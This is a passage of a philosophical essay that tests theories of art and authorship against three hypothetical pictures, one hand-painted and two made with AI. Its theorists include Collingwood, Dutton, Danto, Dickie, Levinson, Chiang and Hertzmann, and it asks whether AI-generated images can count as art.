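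Pictures need a separate argument because a picture of a tree, unlike the word "tree", looks like a tree. People can see faces in damp stains, but Richard Wollheim held that a picture depicts something only when there is a correct thing to see in it, and that in paintings the artist's intention determines what is correct. A viewer may see the actor Charles Laughton, who once played Henry VIII, in Holbein's portrait of the king, but it is not a portrait of Laughton because Holbein meant to paint Henry. This gives a reason to say that picture A shows the brother's tree and picture B shows no particular tree, since B's maker asked only for a cherry tree in winter.

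### Finding out what one feels

Meaning something by a painting is quite different from meaning something by a sentence, since few painters could say what statement a picture of a winter tree makes. In *The Principles of Art* (1938), the Oxford philosopher R. G. Collingwood describes what a painter might be doing. She feels a disturbance but does not yet know what the feeling is. She makes it clear to herself by painting, as a writer does by writing, and only then discovers what she felt. Collingwood calls this expression. He distinguishes it from betraying an emotion, as a frightened person does by turning pale, and from describing one, since "I am sad" only puts the feeling in a class with everyone else's sadness.

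So artists cannot decide in advance what they will express. Collingwood contrasts them with craftsmen, who know what they want before they start, as a joiner knows the measurements of a table. This nearly reverses Aquinas's test, by which a house is true if it matches the form in the architect's mind. For Collingwood, a picture that merely matches a plan is craft, however well it turns out.

Picture B is not expression on this account. The result may have surprised the person who typed the prompt, but being surprised is not the same as getting clear about a feeling. Picture A is expression if the painter learned something about his grief while painting, but not if he only followed a formula for sad trees. Picture C depends on whether the results the artist rejected changed what she was looking for. She may have rejected hundreds without being able to say what she wanted until she saw it,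 and Collingwood thought that painters, too, discover what their subject looks like only as they paint. But she may also have just been choosing among finished pictures.

Collingwood's theory has drawbacks. It excludes much human work, including entertainment, which he was content not to call art. It also places the real work of art in the imagination, so a painting on a wall is only a means of reaching it. And he approved of Coleridge's remark that we know a man for a poet because he makes us poets, meaning that a reader who understands a poem expresses a feeling of her own in its words. A bereaved reader might do that with four lines from a language model, and nothing in the theory seems to rule this out.

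### Performances and forgeries

In his 1979 essay "Artistic Crimes", the philosopher Denis Dutton answered writers such as Arthur Koestler, who thought it mere snobbery to value a painting less after learning it is a forgery. In Dutton's example, a man is thrilled by the speed and control of a pianist on a new recording of Liszt. A friend then tells him that the pianist played at practice tempo and the engineers sped up the tape. The man loses his enthusiasm, though the sound is the same, and Dutton thinks this is entirely reasonable.

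Denis Dutton argues that every work of art is in some sense a performance, the result of someone solving problems with the materials available. We can't judge a performance without knowing what the performer did, and a forgery is objectionable because it misrepresents an achievement. Han van Meegeren's fake Vermeers deceived experts in the 1930s, but painting in Vermeer's manner with Vermeer's pictures to study is a different achievement from working out that manner.

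This argument goes beyond Lange's argument from difficulty, which could rank the three pictures but not sort them into kinds. A car that covers a mile in one minute has not run a very fast mile, so it has no place in the runners' record books. Viewers have to know what sort of performance they are looking at before they can call it good or poor. If someone passes off picture B as a hand-painted canvas, it is a forgery in Dutton's sense, even though it copies nothing. With an honest label it is not a forgery, but most of the achievement belongs to the engineers, as it did with the tape. In picture C, the artist's own achievement lies in choosing, training and reworking, and viewers would misjudge it if they took it for brushwork.

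Dutton is explaining how to appreciate a work, and someone could accept his explanation while insisting that the canvas is distinct from the performance behind it.

### The act as part of the work

Gregory Currie and David Davies close that gap, since both identify the work with an act. That supplies the premise that Leo's argument needed.

Davies and Currie give reasons that have nothing to do with machines. Davies's *Art as Performance* (2004) starts from the methodological rule that a work of art must be something that can have the properties thoughtful critics rightly ascribe to works. Critics call paintings daring, derivative, economical or assured. Something a person did can be daring, unlike a surface with pigment on it. Currie's *An Ontology of Art* (1989) argues against the idea that looking at a painting can reveal everything of aesthetic importance in it.

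An earlier thought experiment by Kendall Walton helps their case. Walton imagined a society that has no painting but makes "guernicas", reliefs with the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica* on surfaces that bulge and dip. Someone who knew only those would probably find Picasso's flat canvas cold and lifeless, where we find it violent. So even our experience of looking at a picture depends on the kind of making we associate with it.

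An obvious objection is that a thing can have a property because of its history without the history being part of it. A man is a widower because his wife died, but her death is not part of him. Picture A may be daring or grieving in the same way and still be just a canvas. Levinson's halfway position, that a musical work is a structure as indicated by a composer at a time, suggests a defender could answer that the act doesn't have to be a component of the work, so long as the work could not have been that work without it. The question is then whether being an artwork is like being a widower or like being a banknote. The widower would have been the same man if his wife had lived, but a banknote that the central bank had not issued would be just a piece of printed paper. Davies's rule favours the banknote comparison, because if he is right about what critics are describing, their descriptions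 would apply to nothing without the act.

Even if Currie and Davies are right, their theories don't fully support Leo. Davies's theory treats A and B as separate works, but it also separates A from the neighbour's painting of the same tree, because each came from a different performance. For B to differ in kind, its making must not count as an artistic act at all. Currie requires a route by which the artist reached the structure, and the program carried out nearly all of that route for B. Davies requires someone who specifies an object in order to make an artistic statement with it, and B's maker specified a tree and a season. B's maker did little, but neither theory sets a minimum for how much an artist must do.

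### How many choices

In "Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art", published in The New Yorker in August 2024, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang offers the generalisation that art results from making a lot of choices. Someone who writes a ten-thousand-word story makes roughly ten thousand choices, while someone who types a hundred-word prompt makes about a hundred. The program has to fill in the rest, either by averaging other writers' choices, which gives bland results, or by imitating a particular style, which gives derivative ones. Chiang thinks the artistry lies in how large-scale and small-scale choices affect each other, so he rejects the idea that the prompt contains the important choices and the program only handles the details.

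Picture B illustrates the ratio well. Its maker contributed five words. If the picture came from a system like Qwen-Image-2.0, the program began with a grid of more than a million random numbers that nobody chose.

Chiang does not object to the tools themselves. He discusses the film director Bennett Miller, who generated more than a hundred thousand images with OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and repeatedly revised his prompts and the pictures to arrive at the twenty he exhibited. Chiang can imagine programs that let artists make a great many choices, but he doubts that companies want to sell them, since these products appeal to people by giving them far more than they put in.

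The usual reply to Chiang is that some great works contain very few choices. A haiku has seventeen syllables, and Marcel Duchamp's *Fountain* (1917) is a urinal that he bought, turned on its back and signed. Chiang's defenders can fairly say that Duchamp's one choice mattered because of everything he knew about the art world he was provoking, but that means the number of choices was not what counted.

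The number of choices is also hard to determine. Suppose the artist of picture C picked one result out of 512. Her selection contains only as much information as nine yes-or-no answers, which are enough to identify one item among 512. But she also looked at 512 pictures and judged each of them. Chiang's comparison of prompts with stories suggests measuring information, while his respect for Miller's work suggests counting decisions. Counting decisions seems closer to what people admire in artists, because each decision is an exercise of judgement. By that measure, B involved perhaps two decisions, writing the prompt and keeping the first result, while A and C each involved hundreds. The case for AI as a tool also has to address whether C's maker had enough control over the outcome.

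Counting choices can't by itself establish a difference in kind, just as the length of a prompt couldn't for the Thomist. That would also require the claim that a program's selections are not choices at all, which Chiang accepts. He observes that a dog or a baby can communicate without words that it is happy to see you, while ChatGPT can produce the words but communicates nothing, because it feels and wants nothing. His view is therefore fundamentally intentionalist, and the number of choices shows how much of a given work the artist's intention shaped.

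### Doing without the author

W. K. Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley argued in "The Intentional Fallacy" (1946) that an author's intention is neither available nor desirable as a standard for judging a literary work. If the poet succeeded, the poem shows what he was trying to do, and if he failed, his plans don't improve it. Asking T. S. Eliot whether a line alludes to John Donne wouldn't settle the question either. A critic who follows them would interpret and judge the widower's lines and the model's identical lines in the same way.

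They did not claim that poems need no authors, however. In a line Michaels quotes, "A poem comes out of a head not a hat." Their essay is about how to judge and read a work once it exists, so someone could agree with all of it and still think that A and B are different kinds of thing. Michaels objects that they mistake an intention for a cause behind the poem. Beardsley's later remarks about misprints, which he extended to verse by computers, threaten intentionalism more, because in them he allows meaning with no author.

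In *What if?*, Bewes objects to Michaels on different grounds. He cites Toni Morrison's argument that the long history of Africans in the United States can be read in Poe, Cather and Hemingway, whatever those authors intended. Bewes thinks intentions contribute to a work's meaning without determining it. If Michaels replies that the intention somehow includes such things, the word covers anything a critic might find. Bewes also recalls that "Against Theory" said the quarrel had no practical stakes because every critic was reading for intention anyway, which was true enough when every text had an author.

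Roland Barthes went further in "The Death of the Author" (1967). He described a text as a space in which "a variety of writings, none of them original, blend and clash", and he left it to the reader to hold them together. Underwood (2023), in *The Empirical Triumph of Theory*, points out how closely this resembles a language model, and suggests that a graduate student who fell asleep in 1982 and woke in 2022 might see the models as a triumph for cultural theory. An essay in Outland argues that people who complain that generated text has no living voice behind it are guilty of logocentrism, Jacques Derrida's term for treating speech as the real thing and writing as a poor substitute.

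If Barthes was right about human writing, then all writing is like the model's poem, and the widower is mistaken to think his lines are special. But Underwood himself notes a difficulty. GPT-3, which simply continued whatever text it received, became much more useful once its developers trained it to tell its own words from those of the person it was answering. Keeping track of who is speaking helps even a language model. Barthes also has to explain how a reader could misread a text, which is impossible if a text means whatever its readers find in it.

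In an earlier essay, Underwood (2021) objects more modestly that in historical disciplines it is far from obvious that all meaning comes down to intentional communication. Historians learn things from parish registers that no clerk was trying to tell them. Michaels would call this evidence, and he compares the difference between meaning and evidence to the difference between saying "that hurts" and crying out in pain. Picture B is evidence in the same way, because it shows what winter trees tend to look like in the training data, and someone could study it for that without supposing that anybody was telling them so.

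### Borrowing an intention

Intentionalists require only that somebody mean the work, and that need not be the machine. The legal scholars Ronald Collins and David Skover argued in *Robotica* (2018) that it can be the receiver. They replaced the wave poem with a peace sign that the tide leaves in the sand at a time of political unrest. A passer-by finds it meaningful, and they think this is enough for American free-speech law to protect comparable output from a computer. The critic Toril Moi makes the related point that, in the original example, we recognise the words in the sand as words and could hardly make ourselves see them as mere marks.

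Siraganian answers that readers' reactions can't change what the marks are. Moi is surely right about the experience, but people also keep seeing a face in a cloud after they know it is a cloud. A viewer who has lost a brother may think of him when looking at picture B, and his grief is real, but he would still be wrong to say the picture is about a brother.

The person who writes the prompt has a better claim to meaning the words. In discussing the word "tall", Hattangadi and Schoubye make an exception for output that is "piggy-backing" on a user's prompt. If the widower tells a model about his wife and asks for four lines, "she" in those lines can refer to her. He might read them at her funeral and mean them, just as people have long meant the verses that someone else composed for the greeting cards they sign.

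Katz's discussion of student essays makes it hard to apply this requirement strictly. A student who stitches together academic-sounding phrases to get a grade intends to fulfil the assignment, but may hardly intend the argument. If that essay counts as a text, so should an AI-generated one that a person has asked for, read and decided to send. The reading matters because someone who forwards a chatbot's letter unread intends little more than to send a letter.

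This makes the plain intentionalist test easy for pictures to pass. Nearly every generated image begins with somebody's request, so few are completely like the wave poem. If the person who typed "a cherry tree in winter" had also lost a brother, and hung picture B in his hallway to remember him, B would mean something because of what he was doing with it, just as a stone he brought home from the beach might. It still wouldn't be an expression in Collingwood's sense, and in Dutton's terms its maker would have performed almost nothing. The artist of picture C doesn't need to give her picture meaning afterwards, because her intention shaped it while she was making it.

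## The case that AI is a tool and the person using it is the artist

In *An open letter to Pope Leo XIV in defence of AI-generated art*, published on 27 October, the French Turkish artist and curator Yavuz (2026) argues that Leo's contrast between human art and what machines produce is a false dichotomy, because many people who generate pictures are artists using a new tool. He places AI as the latest in a line of inventions that began with the brush. If he is right, it hardly matters whether a model has a body, a spark or an intention, since we don't expect a brush to have them.

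Yavuz accepts that AI tools can produce images without purpose or craft, and that people can use them as a substitute for skill. But people also take blurry, over-exposed photographs with a digital camera on automatic settings, and he thinks we choose how far to control our tools. So his letter defends picture C, which an artist spent weeks making with a model, but offers little defense of picture B, the first result of a five-word prompt. He is a little unfair to call the Church anti-AI, since Leo had spoken in January about using such tools wisely.

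### Military film and street cameras

One of Yavuz's examples is the photographer Richard Mosse, who used infrared film for portraits of guerrilla fighters in eastern Congo. The US military developed the film in the 1940s to reveal camouflage in photographs from surveillance planes. It turns living plants magenta, so camouflage stands out against them, and the fighters in Mosse's portraits are surrounded by pink. A tool's original purpose does not limit what an artist can do with it. But the film determined only the colours, and Mosse still chose the men, the place and the moment.

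Jon Rafman's work is a closer match for AI. He looks through Google Street View, whose cameras photograph roads automatically from passing cars, and exhibits screenshots. He took none of the pictures, and as far as anyone knows nobody meant them as art. Yavuz thinks Rafman's work would also be "ontologically lacking" by the pope's standard.

Leo could fairly reply that he was talking about statistical calculation on other people's images, which a street camera does not do, and that Rafman supplies the spark when he chooses a frame. But if choosing a frame is enough for Rafman, then choosing among a model's results could be enough for someone else, and the equipment would no longer determine whether a picture counts as human or machine-made.

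The example is also awkward for Yavuz. The same frame can be a record of a road in Google's database and part of an artwork in Rafman's series. The two look exactly alike, so they differ ontologically without differing aesthetically, as Leo said was possible. But that difference depends on what a person did with the picture.

### Why people credit the artist and not the computer

Aaron Hertzmann, a computer scientist at Adobe Research who has also exhibited his own work, gives the fullest defence of the tool view. *Can Computers Create Art?* (Hertzmann, 2018) starts from how people assign credit. Artists have made pictures with computer programs for decades, and the credit has always gone to a person. When people made hallucinatory images with Google's DeepDream software in 2015, for example, somebody had written the program, and somebody else chose a starting image and reran the software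 with different settings until the result was good. The results could surprise the user, but so can the way watercolour flows on a page. Hertzmann wrote in a 2020 column for *Communications of the ACM* that the tool view was the mainstream one in art and computer science.

People could be wrong to assign credit this way, so Hertzmann also offers an explanation. He thinks art is primarily a social act, something people do for and with other people, and that computers cannot make art for the same reason we do not give gifts to our coffeemakers. He tests this on an imaginary program called The Intent Machine. It invents artistic intentions, such as portraying an ominous landscape, hires people online to carry them out, keeps the best results and writes artist's statements for them. The program supplies the idea and the intent, which is all that many modern artists supply. He predicts that most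 visitors would still call the person who built it the artist, and would see the whole project as a work about computer art.

In 2018 he also compared AI systems to tourists repeating sentences from a phrasebook. That no longer describes them well, but his main argument does not depend on it. He told Bauman (2026), in *Aaron Hertzmann on Caring about People*, that computers have made amazing pictures for decades without anyone regarding them as artists, because we care about other people and art grew out of that care. He added that "treating computers as artists means treating computers as people."

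Some philosophers reach similar conclusions without relying on a theory that art is social. Holtgrave (2025), in *An Agent or a Tool?*, argues that people still do what they did before by different means, and that we credit AI with agency when we lack practical knowledge. Thomson-Jones (2026), in *Rule-Bound Creativity and the Art of Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that generative systems produce genuinely new things. But she argues that creativity requires agency, and that the systems' rules can model some functions of agency without giving the systems agency.

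All this supports the claim that some person is the artist, but it does not settle which person. For picture B, the candidates include whoever typed the prompt, the engineers, and the painters and photographers whose work is in the training data. In *Creating Art with AI*, Anscomb gives the example of *Portrait of Edmond Belamy*, which the art collective Obvious generated with a model trained on 15,000 old portraits. The auction house Christie's sold it in 2018 for $432,000, nearly 45 times the estimate. Christie's advertised it as the work of an algorithm, but Robbie Barrat, the developer behind the model, received neither credit nor money.

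Anscomb also doubts that "tool" is quite the right word. She agrees that current systems have no intentions and only follow other people's reasons. But their results are not random, and the model determines many of the features that viewers admire, so she thinks it may deserve a share of the credit for producing the work. Ordinary tools such as brushes get no such credit. The model's share would be larger if artistic value is purely aesthetic and smaller if it has other components.

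A studio assistant may be a more suitable comparison. The painter Harold Cohen described his relationship to AARON, a drawing program he began writing in the 1970s, in those terms. An artist who uses human assistants is still the author of the work. Cross mentions in *Tool, Collaborator, or Participant* that Jeff Koons relies entirely on assistants for technical skill and calls himself the "idea person". But assistants know what the artist is trying to do and can say why they painted a corner as they did, whereas a model does much of the same work without having reasons of its own.

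### The parallel with photography

People who see AI as a tool most often cite photography as a precedent. In a review of the Paris Salon of 1859, the poet Charles Baudelaire wrote that if photography were allowed to stand in for art in some of its functions, it would soon "supplant or corrupt it altogether". He accepted its use in keeping records for travellers and scientists, but not in anything that depended on imagination. Hertzmann describes two other camps in the long debate that followed. One thought photographs were useful to artists but inferior to paintings, and the other compared photography to etching and expected it to become an equal art. Photographers gradually won acceptance for photography as an art, partly by posing their subjects and reworking prints in the darkroom. In 1910 the Albright Gallery, an art museum in Buffalo, New York, held its first photography exhibition.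 Meanwhile, painters moved away from realism, which cameras could now supply.

This history shows that clever people can be wrong about a new medium, but it doesn't prove that AI's critics are wrong. To show that they are, defenders of the tool view need to answer the best argument against photography.

The philosopher Roger Scruton argued in his 1981 essay "Photography and Representation" that an ideal photograph's relation to its subject is causal and not intentional. A painting of a man shows how the painter thought of him, so the man need not have looked like that, or even have existed. An ideal photograph is made by light from the man reaching the film, so he must have existed and looked roughly as he appears. Scruton concluded that an interest in the photograph is really an interest in the thing photographed. In his view, when a photographer arranges a scene, the scene is the representation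 and the camera records it, and a photographer who retouches the print has started to paint.

Critics replied that hardly any actual photographs fit Scruton's ideal. Dawn Wilson pointed out that exposed film shows no visible picture until somebody develops and prints it, so the decisions made at that stage belong to photography rather than intruding on it. Nigel Warburton argued that a photographer's intentions can show in a body of work, because the photographer repeatedly makes the same sorts of choices. The historian Joel Snyder went further, according to *One Artist's Personal Reflections on Methods and Ethics of Creating Mixed Media* (2022), and held that photographs and paintings represent in the same way and for the same reasons.

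Scruton's main reason for excluding photographs does not apply to picture B. A tree causes a photograph of itself, but B can show a tree that never existed, as a painting can. His deeper worry does apply to B. We can ask why any detail is in a painting and expect the answer to involve the painter. If we ask why a branch in picture B bends to the left, the answer involves random noise and training data, not the person who typed the prompt. The replies to Scruton strengthen the case for picture C a good deal, but they do not do much for B, because B's maker did nothing after the picture appeared and has no body of work.

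The parallel fails in other places. *Everyone Can Be Picasso?* (2023) rejects the comparison with photography because an image model, unlike a camera, must first learn from a huge amount of human artwork. Whether or not that makes the output derivative, it affects what a viewer can credit to the person using the tool. When a photographer leaves something undecided, it depends on the scene. We may admire the cloud in a photograph without supposing that the photographer designed it. When someone leaves something to a model, the result draws on decisions that other artists made, and a viewer who admires the composition of picture B may mistake their skill for the prompter's. Artists who work with collage or musical samples also rely on other people's work, so this does not stop the prompter from being an artist, but it does make it harder to tell what she contributed.

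Hertzmann told Bauman that AI images also differ from photographs in how easily people can identify them. People could always tell a photograph from a painting, so photographers could win recognition for photography as a medium in its own right. But people often cannot tell whether an artist made a picture with AI or by older means, so generated pictures can pass for work in another medium.

### What a person controls

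Cross sees a further gap between models and cameras. A photographer who puts a filter on the lens can in principle know exactly what it will change, while someone who asks a model for a "photorealistic" picture knows only roughly what will come back. This is true, but it concerns prediction more than causation. Running the same model again with the same words, settings and starting noise produces essentially the same picture, so the model is about as regular as a camera. Users can learn to predict the results better with practice, as watercolour painters do, but they are unlikely to remove the uncertainty entirely.

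In *On Vector Agency*, Arielli describes creative control as a spectrum from prompting through curation and editing to tuning the model. The stages differ in the effort they take and in what they let a person achieve.

The prompt "a cherry tree in winter" rules out many pictures but still allows an enormous number, and the model's training and random noise determine which one the user gets. A longer prompt rules out more, but it is hard to specify in words the exact curve of a branch, which a painter can draw with one movement of the wrist.

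Selection lets the artist act on what she sees without having to describe it, but she can only choose from what turns up. Suppose the artist of picture C wants a trunk that leans left, a gap in the upper branches and a broken fence behind the tree, and each appears in one result out of 200. She will need about 200 results to find a particular one of these features and, if the three are independent, about 8 million (200 × 200 × 200) to find all of them in the same picture.

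Editing avoids most of this, because many programs can regenerate one part of a picture and leave the rest alone. She can find a good trunk, keep it, and then search for the gap and the fence separately, which takes about 600 attempts in all. She can also improve the odds by training the model further on pictures she has chosen. If each feature then appears in one result out of ten, all three will appear together about once in a thousand. So an artist who rejects several hundred pictures and ends up with something close to what she wanted has probably done more than select pictures.

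A writer who asks a language model for a poem can read every word of the result and quickly replace any of them, which nobody can do with every mark in a picture. She therefore has complete control over the final version, but she may have done little of the writing. Similarly, we say that a speechwriter wrote a speech even though the politician approved every word.

In *What Makes Creation Human?*, Cao (2026) ties authorship to whether the person's reasons shape the work as it develops. This is a better test than the amount of control, because somebody can write many prompts, generate repeatedly and make the final choice while mostly staying within what the system offered. Cao requires that the person's reasons can form and change during the work, that she reflects on them and adopts them as her own, that they affect what happens next, and that she can reject the system's default direction.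 A system can learn that someone used to like blue without learning what reason she has to use it now.

Picture B fails this test, since its maker kept the first result and had no reason to change his mind. Picture C passes if the artist learned something from her hundreds of rejections and acted on it. The test is hard to apply, because the finished picture doesn't show how it was made. Cao also says that passing it does not by itself make someone a full author. But the test explains why a person can work hard with a model and still contribute little, which a count of hours or prompts does not.

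Some artists don't want control over the result. Cross contrasts the usual approach, in which the picture is the work, with an "exploration paradigm", in which the work is the artist's investigation of the model and the pictures document it, as photographs document a performance. In *Critically Extant* (2022) the artist Sofia Crespo asked an image generator for endangered and extinct species. Her picture of the Taurus gudgeon, a small Turkish freshwater fish, does not look like a fish, because people have put almost no pictures of the species online. Crespo uses the model's failure to show how little attention people pay to these animals.

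Someone could take the spring blossom that an image model drew for "a cherry tree in winter" and exhibit it under its prompt, as a comment on which trees people bother to photograph. On this view, he would have made something, even though he typed only five words and had no control over how the branches were drawn. Cross suspects that the outcry when Jason Allen won a prize with a prompted picture came in large part from the assumption that only the finished image counts.

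### A model made with choirs

The most thorough case of an artist controlling a model is probably *The Call*, an exhibition that Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst opened at the Serpentine gallery in London in October 2024. They began with songs and recordings instead of a finished model. According to Serpentine's *Holly Herndon & Mat Dryhurst*, they composed a songbook of hymns and singing exercises, wrote a protocol for recording it, and recorded fifteen community choirs around the UK. The Art Newspaper (2024) traces the songs to the Sacred Harp, a nineteenth-century American hymn collection, but researchers who worked on the project also say that the artists composed the songbook.

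Ding, Jäger and colleagues report in *My Voice, Your Voice, Our Voice* that Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst designed both the songs and the recording method to suit the training of a choral model. At each session, eight microphones recorded soloists at close range, four recorded the room, and another recorded sound from every direction. Herndon and Dryhurst then trained the models with researchers from the French music institute IRCAM and engineers from Stability AI. The critic in e-flux's *Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst's "The Call"* describes one gallery installation in which computer fans spinning at different speeds played the model's music, and another in which the model generated singing in response to the visitor.

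Herndon and Dryhurst could not have chosen every sound that visitors heard, because visitors' singing prompted some of them. They had less control over each output than the artist of picture C. But they decided what the model would learn, which influenced everything it could sing. They do very well on Cao's test, because their reasons shaped the songs, the recordings and the training before the model produced a note. The Art Newspaper reports that they regard each of these stages, including the dataset and the training, as a work of art.

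*The Call* also weakens the objection that AI, unlike a camera, is built from other people's work. The model depended on other people's performances, but the singers had recorded them for this purpose and knew the artists. In the survey by Ding and colleagues, only 4 per cent of the choristers who answered were uncomfortable with Herndon and Dryhurst making a model from the recordings for the exhibition, while over 25 per cent were uncomfortable with people outside the project training a model on the recordings. These singers had agreed to take part, so they probably view such work more favourably than artists whose pictures a company collected without asking. Even so, many evidently minded who used their voices and for what.

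The survey also bears on who the artist was. More than 92 per cent of the choristers were interested in credit for their choir, and only 34 per cent in credit for themselves. Choirs already work this way, since audiences applaud the composer, the conductor and the choir as a whole. The tool view usually assumes one artist and one tool. *The Call* had two artists, hundreds of singers and a team of engineers, so "the person using it" does not describe them well. But all the candidates for credit are people, as Hertzmann would expect.

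Few AI users have anything like this control. The person who typed the prompt for picture B used a model that other people had trained on data he had no part in choosing.

### Pictures C and B

If the tool view is right, picture C is human art even though a statistical calculation produced it. The illustrator Christoph Niemann, quoted in Willison (2025), objects that his new ideas come from getting lost and running into dead ends while he works, so he can't make art when he is "excluded from the most crucial moments". This accurately describes what the maker of picture B missed. The artist of picture C also ran into several hundred dead ends, though she found each one in a completed picture rather than halfway through a line. An artist who thinks while drawing would lose something important by switching to a model, which is a reason for him to keep drawing but does not show that the maker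 of picture C is not an artist.

The tool view gives much less support for calling the maker of picture B an artist, because a tool makes somebody an artist only if he uses it to do something, and B's maker did very little. Hertzmann sets no minimum of skill or originality for people, and he counts a child's drawing as art even if only the family cares about it. On his theory, B might be a very minor work of art if its maker sent it to a grieving friend. If it stayed in a folder that nobody opened, it would be more like a Street View frame that Rafman never found. Either way, the machine is not the artist, and Yavuz and Leo agree on that.

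Like the Thomist account, the tool view sets no threshold between B and C at which a generated picture becomes art. Photography has never had one either. Most people would say that a print by Alfred Stieglitz is art and a holiday snapshot is not, but they could not say how much care would have made the snapshot art.

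## The case that status or experience, not origin, makes something art

On the tool view, whether picture B is art depends on how much its maker did, and nobody can say how much is enough. In two older groups of theories, it depends instead on how people in the practice of art treat the object, or on what experience the object can offer. Philosophers developed both groups to deal with human art, including some very strange work, and on most versions a machine origin does not settle whether a picture is art.

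### Two things that look the same

In 1964 Andy Warhol exhibited stacks of plywood boxes painted to look like the cartons in which supermarkets received Brillo soap pads. Danto (1964), in *The Artworld*, asked why Warhol's boxes were art when the cartons in the stockroom were not. He thought handwork could not be the reason, because Warhol could have used cardboard or just signed a real carton and still made art, while the Brillo company could have switched to plywood without making any. Danto answered that a theory of art makes the difference. Seeing something as art takes "an atmosphere of artistic theory, a knowledge of the history of art", which he called an artworld. On this view, the boxes could not have been art fifty years earlier.

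Danto also imagined two painters decorating the walls of a science library with *Newton's First Law* and *Newton's Third Law*. Each paints a black horizontal line across a white ground, so the two works look identical. In the first, the line is a lone particle's path, which continues beyond the edges of the picture. In the second, it is the boundary where two masses press against each other. Danto holds that these are different artworks. A philistine he calls Testadura protests that he sees only paint. Danto agrees that there is nothing more to see, but says Testadura has not grasped a special use of the word "is", as when someone points to a white dab in a painting and says "That is Icarus". Danto holds that an object is art only if someone can use this "is" of some part of it.

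The painter of picture A could point to the cherry tree and say "That is my brother." Whoever kept picture B could point and say "That is a cherry tree." This is also an identification of Danto's kind, so B easily meets the condition. In his later theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, a work must also project some attitude towards its subject. Picture C probably does, since its artist kept the results that suited her. B has a subject, but it is hard to say whose attitude to winter trees it projects.

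Both sides of the argument about AI can use Danto's examples. If a grocery carton can become art, it seems arbitrary to refuse an image file, and *AI-Generated Imagery* (2023) presents generated pictures as a new era for the readymade, an ordinary manufactured object that an artist exhibits. In *Just Fake! Why Generative AI Art is a Myth* (Blog of the APA, 2026), the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn argues that since some artworks look like everyday objects, there can also be objects that look like artworks but aren't. She calls generated pictures "fake art" because, in her view, an artwork needs an author who can take aesthetic responsibility for it, and AI can't. She compares prompting to commissioning a picture, though she allows that very ingenious prompting could produce AI-assisted art.

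Leo's claim requires that two things can differ in kind without any visible difference, and Danto's examples support that. Danto writes of "a fundamental contrast between artworks and real objects". But his examples don't support Leo's reason for drawing the line where he does. James Harvey, who designed the real Brillo carton, was also an abstract painter, so the mere thing in Danto's comparison came from a human with artistic training. Things can also cross Danto's line. An artist who piles up real cartons in a gallery has made an artwork, and an artist could presumably do the same with picture B.

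Danto thought that new art also changes old art. Suppose critics describe paintings only as representational or not and as expressionist or not, which allows four styles. If an artist makes a third feature matter, there are eight, and every earlier painting now either has that feature or lacks it. Critics in 1990 had no reason to remark that a painting was not generated by a model. If some model-generated pictures are art, and their origin matters to how we understand them, then critics can also discuss the fact that other pictures were made by hand. On this view, machine-made art would make handmade pictures slightly richer.

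### Presenting something as art

*The Institutional Theory of Art* counts Danto's essay as the first institutional theory, but the essay relies mostly on a body of ideas to explain what makes something art. George Dickie shifted the emphasis to what people do. In 1974 he defined a work of art as an artifact on which somebody, acting on behalf of the artworld, has "conferred the status of candidate for appreciation". Because the artifact only has to be a candidate, it is still art even if every viewer dislikes it.

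Duchamp's *Fountain* is the strongest case for Dickie's theory. Duchamp submitted the signed urinal to a New York exhibition in 1917 under the name R. Mutt. He had not made it, and he later said he had chosen it for its lack of aesthetic features, so neither skill nor beauty explains why museums and historians count it as art. Dickie's explanation is that Duchamp was an artist who offered the urinal as something to appreciate. Vlaad (2026) recounts in *Art, Authorship, and Artificial Intelligence* that Dickie applied the same reasoning to paintings by chimpanzees, which are evidence about chimpanzees in a primatologist's study but may be art in an art gallery.

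Under Dickie's 1974 definition, whether picture B is art depends on what its maker did with it. It is art if he submitted it to an exhibition, because that made it a candidate for appreciation, but not if he used it to fill a space on a slide. The same applies to picture A, so a painter who hid his canvas in the attic would have made no art. That seems wrong, and Levinson used a similar case against Dickie.

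In 1984 Dickie changed the definition to "an artifact of a kind created to be presented to an artworld public". A public is a set of people who are prepared in some degree to understand what an artist presents to them. The words "of a kind" let the hidden painting count as art, since people generally make paintings to show. They also make B's status depend on which kind it belongs to. B probably qualifies if it is classed as a landscape picture, but may not if it is classed as a quick illustration. Dickie also defined an artist as someone who takes part with understanding in making a work of art, so the model could not be B's artist.

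Critics complain that these definitions are circular, since Dickie explains "artist", "work of art", "public" and "artworld" in terms of one another. David Davies pointed out that commerce, which also has makers, products and publics, appears to fit the same pattern. Dickie had also said early on that anyone who sees herself as a member of the artworld is a member. If so, B's maker could turn B into art just by seeing himself as a member, and so could everyone else who generates a picture. An institutional theorist can accept this, because calling something art in the classifying sense is not praise, but a category that anyone can add to at will is of little use to a museum or a prize jury.

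Vlaad tests several theories on *The Electrician*, an image that the photographer Boris Eldagsen generated with DALL-E 2 and entered in a photography competition. It satisfies Dickie's theory because Eldagsen presented it to the judges. It also belongs in the history of art alongside works whose makers left much to a process they did not control, such as John Cage's chance-based music. It clearly has four of the seven features that the philosopher Paul Ziff listed in 1953 as typical of art, though Vlaad is unsure about a fifth, that an artist made it with skill and care. Other philosophers reach the opposite verdict, including Raquel Cascales, who considers generated art from Danto's perspective in Michna's *Art, Aesthetics, and Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

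Vlaad's result is convincing for *The Electrician*, but it doesn't automatically extend to most generated pictures. Eldagsen was an established photographer who entered the image to start an argument about photography, so he is more like Duchamp than like someone who types five words and keeps the first result.

### Regarding it as people regarded earlier art

Levinson's definition of art doesn't require an institution. He defines an artwork as something a person has "seriously intended for regard" in any way that people correctly regard earlier artworks, or once did. A hermit who has never heard of galleries can make art if he intends others, or only himself, to look at his carving as people have correctly looked at earlier carvings. *Fountain* qualifies because Duchamp meant viewers to consider it as they consider sculpture, even if he also meant to provoke them.

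Pictures A and C easily meet Levinson's definition. Aesthetics for Birds, a blog on the philosophy of art, argues that AI art in general does too, and that it is art as much as readymades or photographs are. Whether picture B meets the definition depends on what its maker wanted. He needn't have meant anything by the picture, in Michaels's sense, but he must have seriously intended it for the sort of attention people give to landscapes. He probably did if he hung it up and asked a friend to look at the way the branches divide the sky, but he did not if he only wanted to see whether the program worked.

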